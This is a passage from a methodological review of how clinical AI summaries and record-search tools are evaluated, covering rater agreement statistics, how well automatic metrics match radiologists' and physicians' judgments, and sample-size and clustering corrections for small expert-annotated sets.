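The F1 of 0.39 in Boston is low mainly because one radiologist marked far more sentences than the other. Annotator 2 marked 150 sentences, including 40 of Annotator 1's 53 (75%), but Annotator 1 marked only 27% of Annotator 2's. Even if Annotator 2's 150 sentences had included all 53 of Annotator 1's, F1 would have been 0.52 (106/203). A tool that returned exactly the 40 shared sentences would have a recall of 0.75 against Annotator 1 and 0.27 against Annotator 2.

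These figures also leave out disagreement about which diagnoses to search for. Besides the ten shared queries, Annotator 1 used two others from the existing tree and Annotator 2 used 18, and each invented three more.

The Boston radiologists had no limit on the number of sentences they could mark per query, and a limit would probably have raised the overlap. Another option is to let annotators mark freely and then grade each sentence as essential or supplementary, as in ArchEHR-QA. The evaluator can then calculate F1 for the essential sentences alone.

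### When nearly every rating is good

Raters often give nearly all modern summaries high ratings, which makes kappa hard to interpret. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem starts when one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked a language model's labels for 80 health queries. Both accepted the same label for 92% to 95% of the queries, depending on the type of label, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18.

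*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' discharge summaries for 292 patients with summaries GPT-4o wrote for the same patients. The study took place at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair without knowing which summary a physician had written. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5, and said whether they would trust each summary in routine care.

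The counts in this table come from the study, and the last three columns are calculated from them. Kappa here uses the two raters' pooled answers because the published counts don't show which rater said no.

| Summaries | Both trusted it | One did | Neither did | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | 279 | 13 | 0 | 95.5% | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| Model-written | 249 | 34 | 9 | 88.4% | 0.28 | 0.86 |

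The raters agreed more often on the physicians' summaries, but kappa is lower there, and slightly negative. Whenever one rater answered "no" to a physician's summary, which happened 13 times, the other answered "yes". The ratings therefore give no evidence that clinicians can identify a bad physician-written summary, though there may have been none to identify. For the model's summaries, the raters gave 52 "no" answers, and in 18 of those cases (35%) the other rater also answered "no". AC1 is high for both groups because the two raters usually gave the same answer, whether or not they could tell good summaries from bad ones. Readers also need the counts to see how often the raters agreed on a "no".

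Mehri and colleagues reported an AC2 of 0.74 for the completeness of the model's summaries and 0.93 for their correctness. However, the raters did not have the full patient record, so their agreement on correctness shows only that both found the text plausible. The median correctness score was 5 for both kinds of summary, and the team acknowledges that scores so close to the top may have hidden small differences.

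### When an average makes agreement look better

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), a study led from Ghent in Belgium, had an unusually large panel of 31 clinicians. Each evaluated summaries of the same 30 discharge letters, which the researchers had altered to protect patients' privacy. The form had 61 yes-or-no questions about layout, 33 about content, and an overall score from 1 to 4.

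The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, with a range from 0.07 to 0.56, but the ICC was 0.945. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the layout questions, where nearly every answer was "yes". A simpler possibility is that the ICC describes the average of all 31 clinicians, though they don't state which form they used. If it does, the standard conversion gives 0.36 for one clinician, the same as the median kappa. For the content questions, the conversion turns an ICC of 0.908 into 0.24, close to the Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 that they calculated separately.

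By the same conversion, the ICC of the overall score falls from 0.776 to 0.10, so a single clinician's overall score would be a very poor guide to which summaries were better. One likely reason is that the summaries differed little in quality, since all 30 came from the same model and prompt and almost 70% of the ratings were "good" or "very good".

Some of the disagreement was about what the questions meant. The clinicians agreed least on the medication section, where they interpreted one of the model's instructions, "show temporary medication", differently. In another case, a letter listed vitamin D at admission but not at discharge, and the model described it as "unchanged". Some clinicians called that a hallucination and others did not.

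Agreement can vary widely between criteria on the same form. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated AI-written health summaries. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.65 for relevance, 0.42 for harm and −0.09 for whether the reasoning was justifiable. Evaluators should report agreement separately for each criterion and not draw conclusions from a criterion where raters agree no better than chance.

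### Where the disagreement comes from

HealthBench is a set of test conversations about health from OpenAI. Physicians judged whether a model's answer in a conversation met a particular criterion, yes or no. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The researchers then split the variance of the yes-or-no labels into three parts:

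- 2.4% came from the physician, because some are stricter than others.
- 15.8% came from the criterion, because some are harder to meet.
- 81.8% remained unexplained.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers that both physicians noticed, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, and a dispute rate of 22.5% implies that disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the total variance. The rest of the 81.8%, about 20% of the total variance, would be real differences between the answers.

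Because the share for physicians is small, replacing strict or lenient raters would not reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the dispute rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria didn't explain much of the disagreement either.

Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

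| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity made no difference. This is encouraging because evaluators can supply context but cannot remove medical ambiguity. For a record summary, the likely gaps are the reason for the scan, the date of a finding and the meaning of a term on the form. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disputes, so better instructions will not remove most of them.

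Some of the rest may come from physicians disagreeing with themselves. Nobody in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. An evaluator can check for this by repeating a few early cases in the last session, since raters who often contradict themselves cannot be expected to agree with each other.

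### What evaluators can do about low agreement

With a fixed budget, evaluators can have more raters judge each item or have the same raters judge more items. Suppose there is time for 60 ratings and the ICC for one rater is 0.40. The variance of the tool's mean score, as a share of the variance of single ratings, is then about:

0.40 / number of cases + 0.60 / number of ratings

The variance of the mean score is 0.017 with one rating for each of 60 cases and 0.023 with two ratings for each of 30 cases, so rating more cases gives a more precise mean. But one rating per case gives no way to measure agreement. A reasonable compromise is to have two raters share 15 cases and divide another 30 between them, which covers 45 cases with the same 60 ratings. The calculation ignores differences in strictness between raters, and adding cases does not cancel those differences.

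Other research supports using more raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest budget that could reliably tell two models apart almost always included more than ten raters per item. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounted for the same people rating many items. On a set of social media comments labeled for toxicity, this raised the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. One rater per comment was still enough for accuracy, but measures that compare the whole spread of answers did best with 10 to 40. Using that many raters is realistic for social media comments, but ten radiologists rating 30 record summaries at 11 minutes per summary would need 55 hours in total.

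Training takes each rater a few hours, or several days for PDSQI-9. It helps most with the kind of disagreement seen in Ghent, where clinicians understood the same words differently. In a short version, raters each judge five practice cases alone, compare their answers, and rewrite any definition they read differently. The practice cases should not count toward the results. Too much training may teach raters to repeat the trainer's opinion, and their agreement would then be higher than that of the radiologists who will use the tool.

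In adjudication, another expert settles the items on which raters disagree. This adds fairly little work, since 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench would have needed it, but it misses errors that all the raters overlooked. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied this problem using short sections of chatbot answers to medical questions. Annotators disagreed about whether 402 sections contained an error, and a language model flagged another 389 that they had not marked. Medical experts reviewed these and 43 others, and found errors in about 84% of the 834. The language model had missed about a quarter of those errors, so it could not have replaced the annotators.

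The experts' judgments were also open to question. Two experts reviewed each of 114 sections and agreed on 92 (81%). Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, partly because they labeled almost everything an error. The sections had been chosen for suspected errors, which makes a high share of errors likely and may also have led the experts to expect them.

Evaluators who adjudicate disagreements should calculate agreement from the raters' original independent judgments and keep those judgments in the data file. The adjudicated data contain only one answer per item and don't show which answers were contested.

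Evaluators can also include the disagreement in the scoring. With the Boston marks, the 40 sentences that both radiologists chose could have a gain of 2 in the NDCG formula, and the 123 that only one chose could have a gain of 1. A tool would then get the most credit for evidence that both found relevant, and some credit for a sentence that only the more thorough radiologist wanted. This requires at least two annotators for every case, and two is a bare minimum because a split between two people doesn't show which view is more common. If even that is too expensive, evaluators can have two annotators mark a subset and report the tool's score against each separately.

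## How far automatic metrics agree with expert ratings

Expert ratings take a long time, so evaluators would like to replace some of them with an automatic metric. This makes sense only if the metric ranks summaries or tools roughly as experts do. The rankings can differ, and so can the size of the gaps between the items ranked. In the Boston study, the trained tool beat word matching by 69% on the marked sentences but by only 8% in the expert ratings.

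### Rank correlations

To test a metric, experts rate a set of summaries and a program scores the same summaries. A rating from 1 to 5 and a ROUGE score between 0 and 1 are on different scales, so researchers usually compare only the order. Spearman's rho does this with ranks:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items, and d is the difference between an item's rank on the metric and its rank in the ratings. Kendall's tau counts pairs of items instead:

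tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both equal 1 when the metric and the experts give the same order, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders give values around 0. Tau is easier to interpret, since a tau of 0.50 means the metric and the experts agree on the order of 75% of the pairs. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not comparable.

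### Six averages from Moscow

For *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, a team in Moscow selected 30 patients who had had an abdominal CT. Six language models summarized each patient's record for a radiologist, which gave 180 summaries. Eighteen radiologists rated them in groups of three, and each group agreed on one score per criterion. The team calculated the metrics against the record itself. The table shows some of the averages:

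| Model | Completeness (1–5) | Redundancy (5 = none) | Hallucination item (0 or 1) | METEOR | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.93 | 3.20 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.87 | 4.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70 | 4.20 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.17 | 3.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.57 | 3.17 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.30 | 3.17 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

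ROUGE-1 is the single-word form of ROUGE. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word.

The team called the metrics "poorly applicable" to its task because of how they work. It did not publish their correlations with the ratings, but the models' average scores allow a rough check. METEOR and completeness put the six models in the same order, except that second and third place are swapped. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Kendall's tau is 0.87, because 14 of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order. For ROUGE-1 and completeness, rho is 0.77 and tau is 0.60.

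Six models are too few to prove much, even though these figures look much better than "poorly applicable". A random order of six models would reach a rho of at least 0.77 about one time in 20. It would reach 0.94 only about one time in 120, but the study's five metrics and six criteria give 30 correlations to choose from. The ROUGE-1 figure also depends on the two weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. Without them, its rho drops to 0.20, because ROUGE-1 ranks the three models with the most complete summaries in reverse order. ROUGE-1 therefore helped separate weak models from strong ones, but not choose among the strong ones.

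Each average combines 30 summaries, so the averages also don't show whether METEOR agrees with the experts on individual summaries. METEOR could have scored the worse summary higher for many patients and still produced this table. Readers cannot calculate the correlation across individual summaries, though the team could do so from its 180 pairs of ratings and scores.

Llama 3.2 3B, which scored highest on METEOR, was the most complete model but also one of the most redundant. A summary that copies more of the record shares more words with it and is likely to be more complete and more redundant. METEOR may therefore have measured little more than length, and reporting average word counts would help settle this.

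It is unclear how the hallucination item was scored. According to the study's list of criteria, 1 means that the summary contains information absent from the source. By that definition, 90% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B contained unsupported statements, although it had the best average ratings for relevance, redundancy and structure. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest ratings overall, would have hallucinated least. The radiologists probably gave a 1 to summaries without hallucinations, but this isn't certain, because a fuller summary has more chances to include an error. ROUGE-1 has a rho of 0.90 with this item, which is one of its best results if 1 means no hallucinations and its worst if 1 means the opposite.

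### Item level, system level and pooling

The Moscow figures are system-level correlations, which compare the average scores of whole tools. An item-level correlation compares single summaries. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for both, where C is any correlation coefficient, such as rho or tau:

system level = C(each tool's average rating, each tool's average metric score)

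item level = average over all cases of C(ratings of the outputs for one case, metric scores of the same outputs)

This item-level formula compares only summaries of the same patient's record. Other researchers pool all the summaries and calculate a single correlation, which also compares summaries of different patients' records.

In this invented example, three tools each summarize three records. Every cell gives the expert's rating, then the metric's score.

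| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5, 0.30 | 4, 0.50 | 1, 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Case 2 | 4, 0.80 | 2, 0.60 | 3, 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Case 3 | 3, 0.70 | 4, 0.40 | 2, 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Average | 4.0, 0.60 | 3.3, 0.50 | 2.0, 0.43 | 1.00 |

The system-level tau is 1, but the item-level tau, averaged over the three cases, is −0.11. The metric scores some summaries too high and others too low, and these errors cancel out when the scores are averaged for each system.

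Which level matters depends on how the metric is used. A hospital choosing among several tools needs a high system-level correlation. A developer whose tool writes five drafts and keeps the best one needs a high within-case correlation. Software that warns radiologists about every summary scoring below a fixed threshold needs a high pooled correlation, because the threshold has to work across patients.

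### Ranking 28 systems that answer patients' questions

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, tested metrics at the system level on the ArchEHR-QA cases. They collected 2,800 answers, one from each of 28 systems for each of 100 cases. Three raters from a group of 26 medical students rated each answer, and a physician reviewed each student's first five ratings. The students judged whether the answer addressed the question, whether it used evidence from the note, and whether it used general medical knowledge.

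For the first judgment, BERTScore did best when the reference was an answer written by a clinician. Its tau was 0.56, meaning it agreed with the students on 78% of the pairs of systems, while ROUGE-1's tau was 0.44. When the reference was instead the question and the essential sentences of the note, some correlations turned negative, including BLEU's at −0.39. The students gave low ratings mainly to answers that restated the note without addressing the question, and such answers share many words with the note.

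Citation F1 had a tau of only 0.33 to 0.39 with the ratings for use of evidence, depending on how the researchers combined the three ratings, although retrieval metrics should predict these ratings because they score the sentences that an answer cites. Recall did about as well (0.32 to 0.39), and precision did worse (0.11 to 0.16). SARI, a word-overlap score from research on simplifying text, reached 0.55 to 0.66 when used to compare answers with the note. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest that the citation metrics did worse than SARI because nearly all the systems choose their citations in a separate step, so citation F1 measures how well that step worked rather than how the text uses the evidence.

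The rating question may be equally responsible for the weak agreement between the metrics and the ratings. Clinicians rated an answer "yes" if the note supported at least one of its statements, and 83% of their judgments were "yes". An answer with one supported statement got the same rating as one that covered every essential sentence, although their citation recall would be very different.

The best tau on the main question was 0.56, which is weaker agreement than the paper's abstract suggests when it says automated rankings "closely matched human ratings". The systems also differed widely, with strict citation F1 scores from 20% to 62%, which makes them easier for a metric to rank than a few similar products.

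### Metrics for radiology reports

Several of the studies that compare metrics with radiologists' judgments concern reports that a model writes from the scan itself. The task differs from summarizing a record, but the scoring problem is similar, since a program compares a short medical text with one reference. Three of the metrics were designed for radiology:

- CheXbert F1 labels 14 chest findings as present or absent in both texts and compares the labels.
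- RadGraph F1 extracts body parts, findings and the links between them, and measures the overlap.
- GREEN uses a language model trained to list the errors in a report, and separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones.

In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists count the errors in 624 model-written sections of chest X-ray reports, three for each of 208 references. The team could therefore calculate tau both across all 624 texts and within each group of three.

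*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metric variants. One model wrote ten reports for each of 97 chest X-rays. Two radiologists checked the reports against the images, noting for each of 12 categories whether it was relevant and whether the report had it right. A report was acceptable if it made no error in a relevant category, and 39.4% of the 970 reports met this standard. The team then averaged the scores of the ten reports for each X-ray and calculated rho across the 97 averages.

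In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had clinical experts rate 175 chest CT reports, 25 from each of seven models. For each model, they chose the reports on which eight metrics disagreed most with one another.

The table gives the correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means the metric agrees with the radiologists. The first two columns are taus from Xu and colleagues, and the last two are rhos from the other two studies.

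| Metric | All texts pooled | Within the same X-ray | Averages per X-ray | Cases where metrics conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.01 (not significant) | not listed | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| BLEU | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.07 | not listed | −0.13 (not significant) | not tested |

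BERTScore and BLEU pass when the program compares only texts about the same X-ray, but fail when all the texts are in one list. This is likely due in part to length, since long report sections leave room for more errors and more matching phrases, so errors and BLEU can rise together across patients. Comparing three versions of the same section removes most of that effect. The BLEU figure within X-rays uses only 89 of the 208 groups, probably because all three texts had the same BLEU score in most of the others.

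GREEN passes in every column, but its tau of 0.20 within X-rays means that it orders only about 60% of pairs as the radiologists do. Xu and colleagues also found that the metrics tracked missing findings better than false ones. CheXbert F1 had a tau of 0.50 within X-rays for significant omissions, but no metric did significantly better than chance for invented findings, wrong locations or wrong severity. No metric tracked the number of insignificant errors either, though that matters less.

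The 0.70 that Kontogeorgis and colleagues found for GREEN is compatible with the 0.20 because it is a rho, uses averages of ten reports, and compares X-rays with each other. It shows that GREEN scores are low for the X-rays on which the model often fails. The study doesn't show whether GREEN could pick the best of the ten reports. The radiologists rated only the 97 of 293 cases they could finish, so the sample is not random.

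The 0.70 in the CT study is a poor estimate of how well the metrics usually agree with experts, because the study selected reports on which the eight metrics contradicted each other. Some metrics must be wrong on such reports, which makes these reports useful for telling the metrics apart. The two expert raters sought a second opinion only on ambiguous cases, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed.

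Sharma and colleagues also ran two tests that need no raters. In the first, a language model reworded the reports without changing their medical content, which lowered the text-overlap scores by up to 49%. In the second, the model put errors into correct reports. A single error lowered GREEN by 0.08. Several errors lowered GREEN by 0.61 but BERTScore by only 0.02. Nobody checked the model's edits independently. An evaluator could run the same tests on a few reference texts in an afternoon, and a clinician could check the edits quickly.

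### Why metrics and experts disagree

One cause of disagreement with experts is that metrics based on a reference text measure similarity to it, so they can't show that a summary is better than the reference. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2023), ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts. They preferred the model's summary in 36% of comparisons and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two as equivalent in the rest. Because a summary much better than the reference and one much worse would both score low, Van Veen and colleagues correlated the metrics with the size of the physicians' preference and ignored its direction. Bednarczyk and colleagues question whether the study supports the claim in its title, but the measurement problem does not depend on that claim.

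References can also be wrong or incomplete. The radiologists who worked with Kontogeorgis and colleagues judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable by the same rules they applied to the model's output. If the original report missed a finding and the model caught it, CheXbert F1 counts the model's correct statement as an error. Even a correct and complete reference is often only one of several valid answers, as the BRIE physicians showed.

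A reference summary may contain facts that were missing from the model's input. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, used a language model to split physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts. The notes given to the summarizing models supported only 18.8% of these facts. The others may have come from talks with the patient, decisions on the last day, the doctor's own conclusions, or test results and medication orders that the team did not give the models.

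For each stay, the team measured how much the generated summary overlapped with the physician's on supported facts and on unsupported facts. For summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with overlap on unsupported facts (rho = 0.49) than on supported ones (0.10). BLEU showed the same pattern (0.43 and 0.04). A higher score therefore mostly reflected agreement on content that the model could not have read in the notes. A model judged these overlaps, though clinicians agreed with 38 of the 40 judgments they checked. Evaluators of record summaries can avoid the problem by having annotators write the reference from exactly the notes that the tool will search.

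Shared wording is another source of misleading scores. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, tested a model that writes reports on three-dimensional X-ray scans of the jaw and teeth. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated moderately with expert judgments (rho between −0.32 and −0.56, negative because lower ratings and error counts are better). But the model's reports scored higher on ROUGE-L than those of radiologists with one or two years' experience after certification (0.47 against 0.41), even though expert radiologists rated the model's reports less useful in the clinic (2.91 against 2.42, where 1 is best).

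Wu and colleagues suspect that stock phrases raise reports' automatic scores. In one of their examples, the model's report and the reference open with almost the same sentence about the regions the scan covers, a sentence the less experienced radiologist left out. But the model's report placed a root filling in tooth 12 instead of tooth 21. The expert radiologist ranked the model's report sixth of seven, one place below the less experienced radiologist's.

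Most metrics also give every error the same weight. CheXbert F1, for example, counts missing a collapsed lung and inventing a minor bone change as one error each. GREEN separates significant from insignificant errors, and Kontogeorgis and colleagues think this is why it agreed most closely with the radiologists.

Summary length affects both metric scores and expert ratings. Longer summaries contain more of the reference's words and facts, and raters may reward them for completeness or penalize them for padding. An evaluator can check for this by correlating word count with the ratings. If a metric's correlation is no higher, word count predicts the ratings just as well.

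### The ceiling from noisy ratings

Even a perfect metric can't match ratings that contain random noise. Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric)

A perfect metric has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so the most it can reach is:

ceiling = √(reliability of the ratings)

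The reliability is the ICC of the scores that the evaluator compares with the metric. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, the ICCs for the average of four physicians were 0.48 for use of context, 0.42 for harm and 0.39 for personalization. Their mean is about 0.43, which puts the ceiling on a metric's correlation with the ratings at √0.43 = 0.66. A metric with a correlation of 0.50 would reach about three quarters of that ceiling. For a single physician, the standard conversion gives a reliability of about 0.16 and a ceiling of 0.40.

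The correlation between two panels' ratings is lower than the ceiling because both sets of ratings contain noise. Ratings from another four physicians of the same kind would be expected to correlate with those from the first four at about 0.43. A metric that correlates with the first panel's ratings at 0.50 would therefore predict them better than a second panel would.

Averaging ratings from more experts raises the maximum agreement an automatic metric can reach with them. For the PDSQI-9 usefulness scores, that maximum would be 0.59 with one rater and 0.87 with the average of five.

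The formula assumes that the raters' errors are random and unrelated to the metric's. If the raters and the metric both score long summaries higher, their correlation can exceed the ceiling without being good evidence that the metric measures quality. The formula applies strictly to Pearson correlations and only roughly to rho. An ICC estimated from a dozen cases is uncertain, and so is the ceiling calculated from it.

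Noise in the ratings matters much less at the system level, because averaging over many cases removes most of it. The students who worked with Soni and Demner-Fushman agreed poorly on single answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 on whether an answer addressed the question. But when the researchers ranked the 28 systems using only one or two of the three ratings per answer, the ranking correlated with the one from all three ratings at a tau of 0.91 or higher. This correlation is somewhat inflated because the full set includes the smaller sets of ratings. Still, noise is unlikely to be the main reason why BERTScore reached only 0.56.

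### When a metric is good enough to screen tools

A metric can be good enough to remove weak candidates before experts rate the rest. If a team has 28 versions of a tool and time to rate five, a tau of 0.56 makes it likely, though not certain, that the best version is in the metric's top ten. Keeping those ten and narrowing them to five by another method is safer than buying the version the metric ranks first. A metric is also useful for checking updates, because a sharp fall in fact recall after a software change is worth investigating even if the metric ranks similar tools badly.

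Both uses assume that the metric's scores have already agreed with expert ratings on similar cases and that the candidates resemble one another. The candidates should work from the same records under the same length limit. Comparing an extractive tool with an abstractive one on word overlap violates the second assumption, as does comparing a model that has learned the hospital's stock phrases with a doctor who doesn't use them.

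Automatic metrics are not good enough to choose between two tools with similar scores. In the Moscow table, the three most complete models differ by only 0.03 on ROUGE-1, which ranks them in the wrong order. Metrics also shouldn't be used to judge whether a tool is safe, because the radiology metrics mostly failed to track invented findings and wrong severity, which are among the errors most likely to mislead a reader.

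Using a metric to judge single summaries requires much stronger evidence, because the errors no longer cancel. It may be possible when the metric and the raters measure the same narrow thing. *MAPLE* (2026) tested this for a system that summarizes medical text by topic and links phrases to their evidence. Human judges made 2,688 small judgments, such as whether a statement can be traced to its source, and the researchers combined them with the same formulas that the automatic metrics use. Across 160 single summaries, every metric correlated strongly with its human counterpart, and the published significance levels imply a rho of at least about 0.6. A metric that passes such a test can be used for the tracing, but the radiologist still has to judge whether the statement helps with the scan.

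## Drawing conclusions from a small expert-annotated set

Evaluators use expert ratings to check automatic metrics, but these ratings often come from only a few dozen cases and would have been different with different patients. Before naming the better tool, an evaluator has to estimate how much the result depends on which cases were in the set.

### An interval for the Boston ratings

In the Boston study by McInerney and colleagues, a radiologist judged 18.6% of the trained tool's sentences relevant, against 17.3% for word matching, with about 450 judged sentences per tool. If all these judgments were independent, the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies from one sample to the next, would be:

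standard error of the difference = √(0.186 × 0.814 / 450 + 0.173 × 0.827 / 450) = 0.026

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true difference. Here the observed difference is 0.013, so the interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.06. The ratings are compatible with anything from word matching being 4 points better to the trained tool being 6 points better.

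On the sentences that radiologists had marked in advance, the trained tool's precision at 20 was 0.059 higher, which is also inside this interval. There were too few ratings to confirm or contradict that result.

### Why 450 judgments count as fewer

The interval above is too narrow because the judgments were not independent. They covered 23 queries about seven patients. Most sentences returned for a query about a disease will be relevant if the patient's notes mention it on every page, and hardly any will be if the notes barely mention it. A rater who has made 15 judgments on one query can therefore often guess the next five.

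Statisticians call this clustering. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the two extremes for surveys that sample patients from medical practices. If patients in the same practice are no more alike than other patients, each one counts fully. If they are identical, there is no point in surveying more than one per practice. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual formula for cases in between:

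design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of judgments / design effect

Here m is the average number of judgments per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between clusters. With 20 sentences per query and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 450 sentences give about as much information as 155 independent ones. The interval for the Boston difference then widens to about −0.07 to +0.10.

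The value of 0.1 is an assumption because McInerney and colleagues did not report ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the 450 sentences would provide about as much information as 231 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.3, only 67. Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of language models that give up correct medical answers under pressure, planned for 48 items per medical question and assumed a ρ of 0.05, which gives a design effect of 3.35.

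For the same number of judgments, it is better to have more queries and fewer sentences per query:

| Queries | Sentences rated per query | Design effect (ρ = 0.1) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 20 | 2.9 | 155 |
| 45 | 10 | 1.9 | 237 |
| 90 | 5 | 1.4 | 321 |

If raters judge only five sentences per query, the evaluator should pick them at random from the tool's top 20, so that the result still estimates precision at 20. Rating fewer sentences saves less time than the table suggests if the rater has to read each patient's history first.

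Sentences about the same patient also resemble each other, even when they answer different queries. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 70 for seven patients and ρ = 0.1. The Boston raters judged about 64 sentences per patient for each tool, which would be equivalent to 61 independent sentences. Tripling the number of sentences to about 200 per patient would raise the effective sample size only to 67, while spreading the original 450 judgments over 14 patients would raise it to 109.

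These losses are common in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) studied DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error three times as large. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a more extreme case from a project to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. The test set had 17,942 rows, but a program generated them all from nine sentences by changing greetings, dates and closing lines. Bayizere concludes that this set supports no verdict, and recommends stating the number of distinct sentences next to every result. For a record-search tool, the equivalent is to state the number of patients, queries and raters next to the number of judgments.

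### Planning the number of cases

The number of cases a study needs depends on the power the evaluator wants, which is the chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the true difference has a chosen size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two percentages, the number of independent judgments per tool is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and δ is the difference to detect. For the Boston difference of 0.013, n is about 13,700 sentences per tool. Rating both tools would take roughly 400 hours at the speed of the radiologists who worked with Ahsan and colleagues. Detecting a 10-point difference, from 17.3% to 27.3%, would take about 270 sentences per tool. A design effect of 2.9 raises these sample sizes to about 40,000 sentences (2,000 queries) and 780 sentences (39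 queries) per tool.

The larger study is unnecessary because a difference of 0.013 means one extra relevant sentence in every four lists of 20, which no radiologist would notice. The evaluator should start with the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which tool to buy, and check whether the available time is enough to detect it.

The same formula can be used to estimate how large a difference a finished study could have detected. With 450 judgments per tool, the Boston ratings had 80% power to detect a difference of about 7.6 points if the judgments were independent, or about 13 points after correcting for clustering. A significant result from a study this small can also be misleading. If the true difference were 0.013, the study would have only an 8% chance of a significant result, and any significant result would show a difference of at least 0.05, nearly four times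 the true one. About one in twelve of these significant results would favor the wrong tool.

Many rating studies are too small to reliably detect modest differences between systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated the most common design at a large language-processing conference in 2019, in which three people rated each of 100 items. Under typical conditions, this design was too small unless the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of news summaries, found that when two systems differed by one or two points on ROUGE-1 recall, power was about 0.20 with 100 examples and about 0.50 with 500.

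The result of a power calculation depends on the assumed size of the difference. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, tested 11 language models that turn hospital discharge summaries into dated timelines for patients with a mental health diagnosis. They used 52 documents, a number they calculated for a chi-square test, which compares counts:

N = 12.99 / w² = 12.99 / 0.5² = 52

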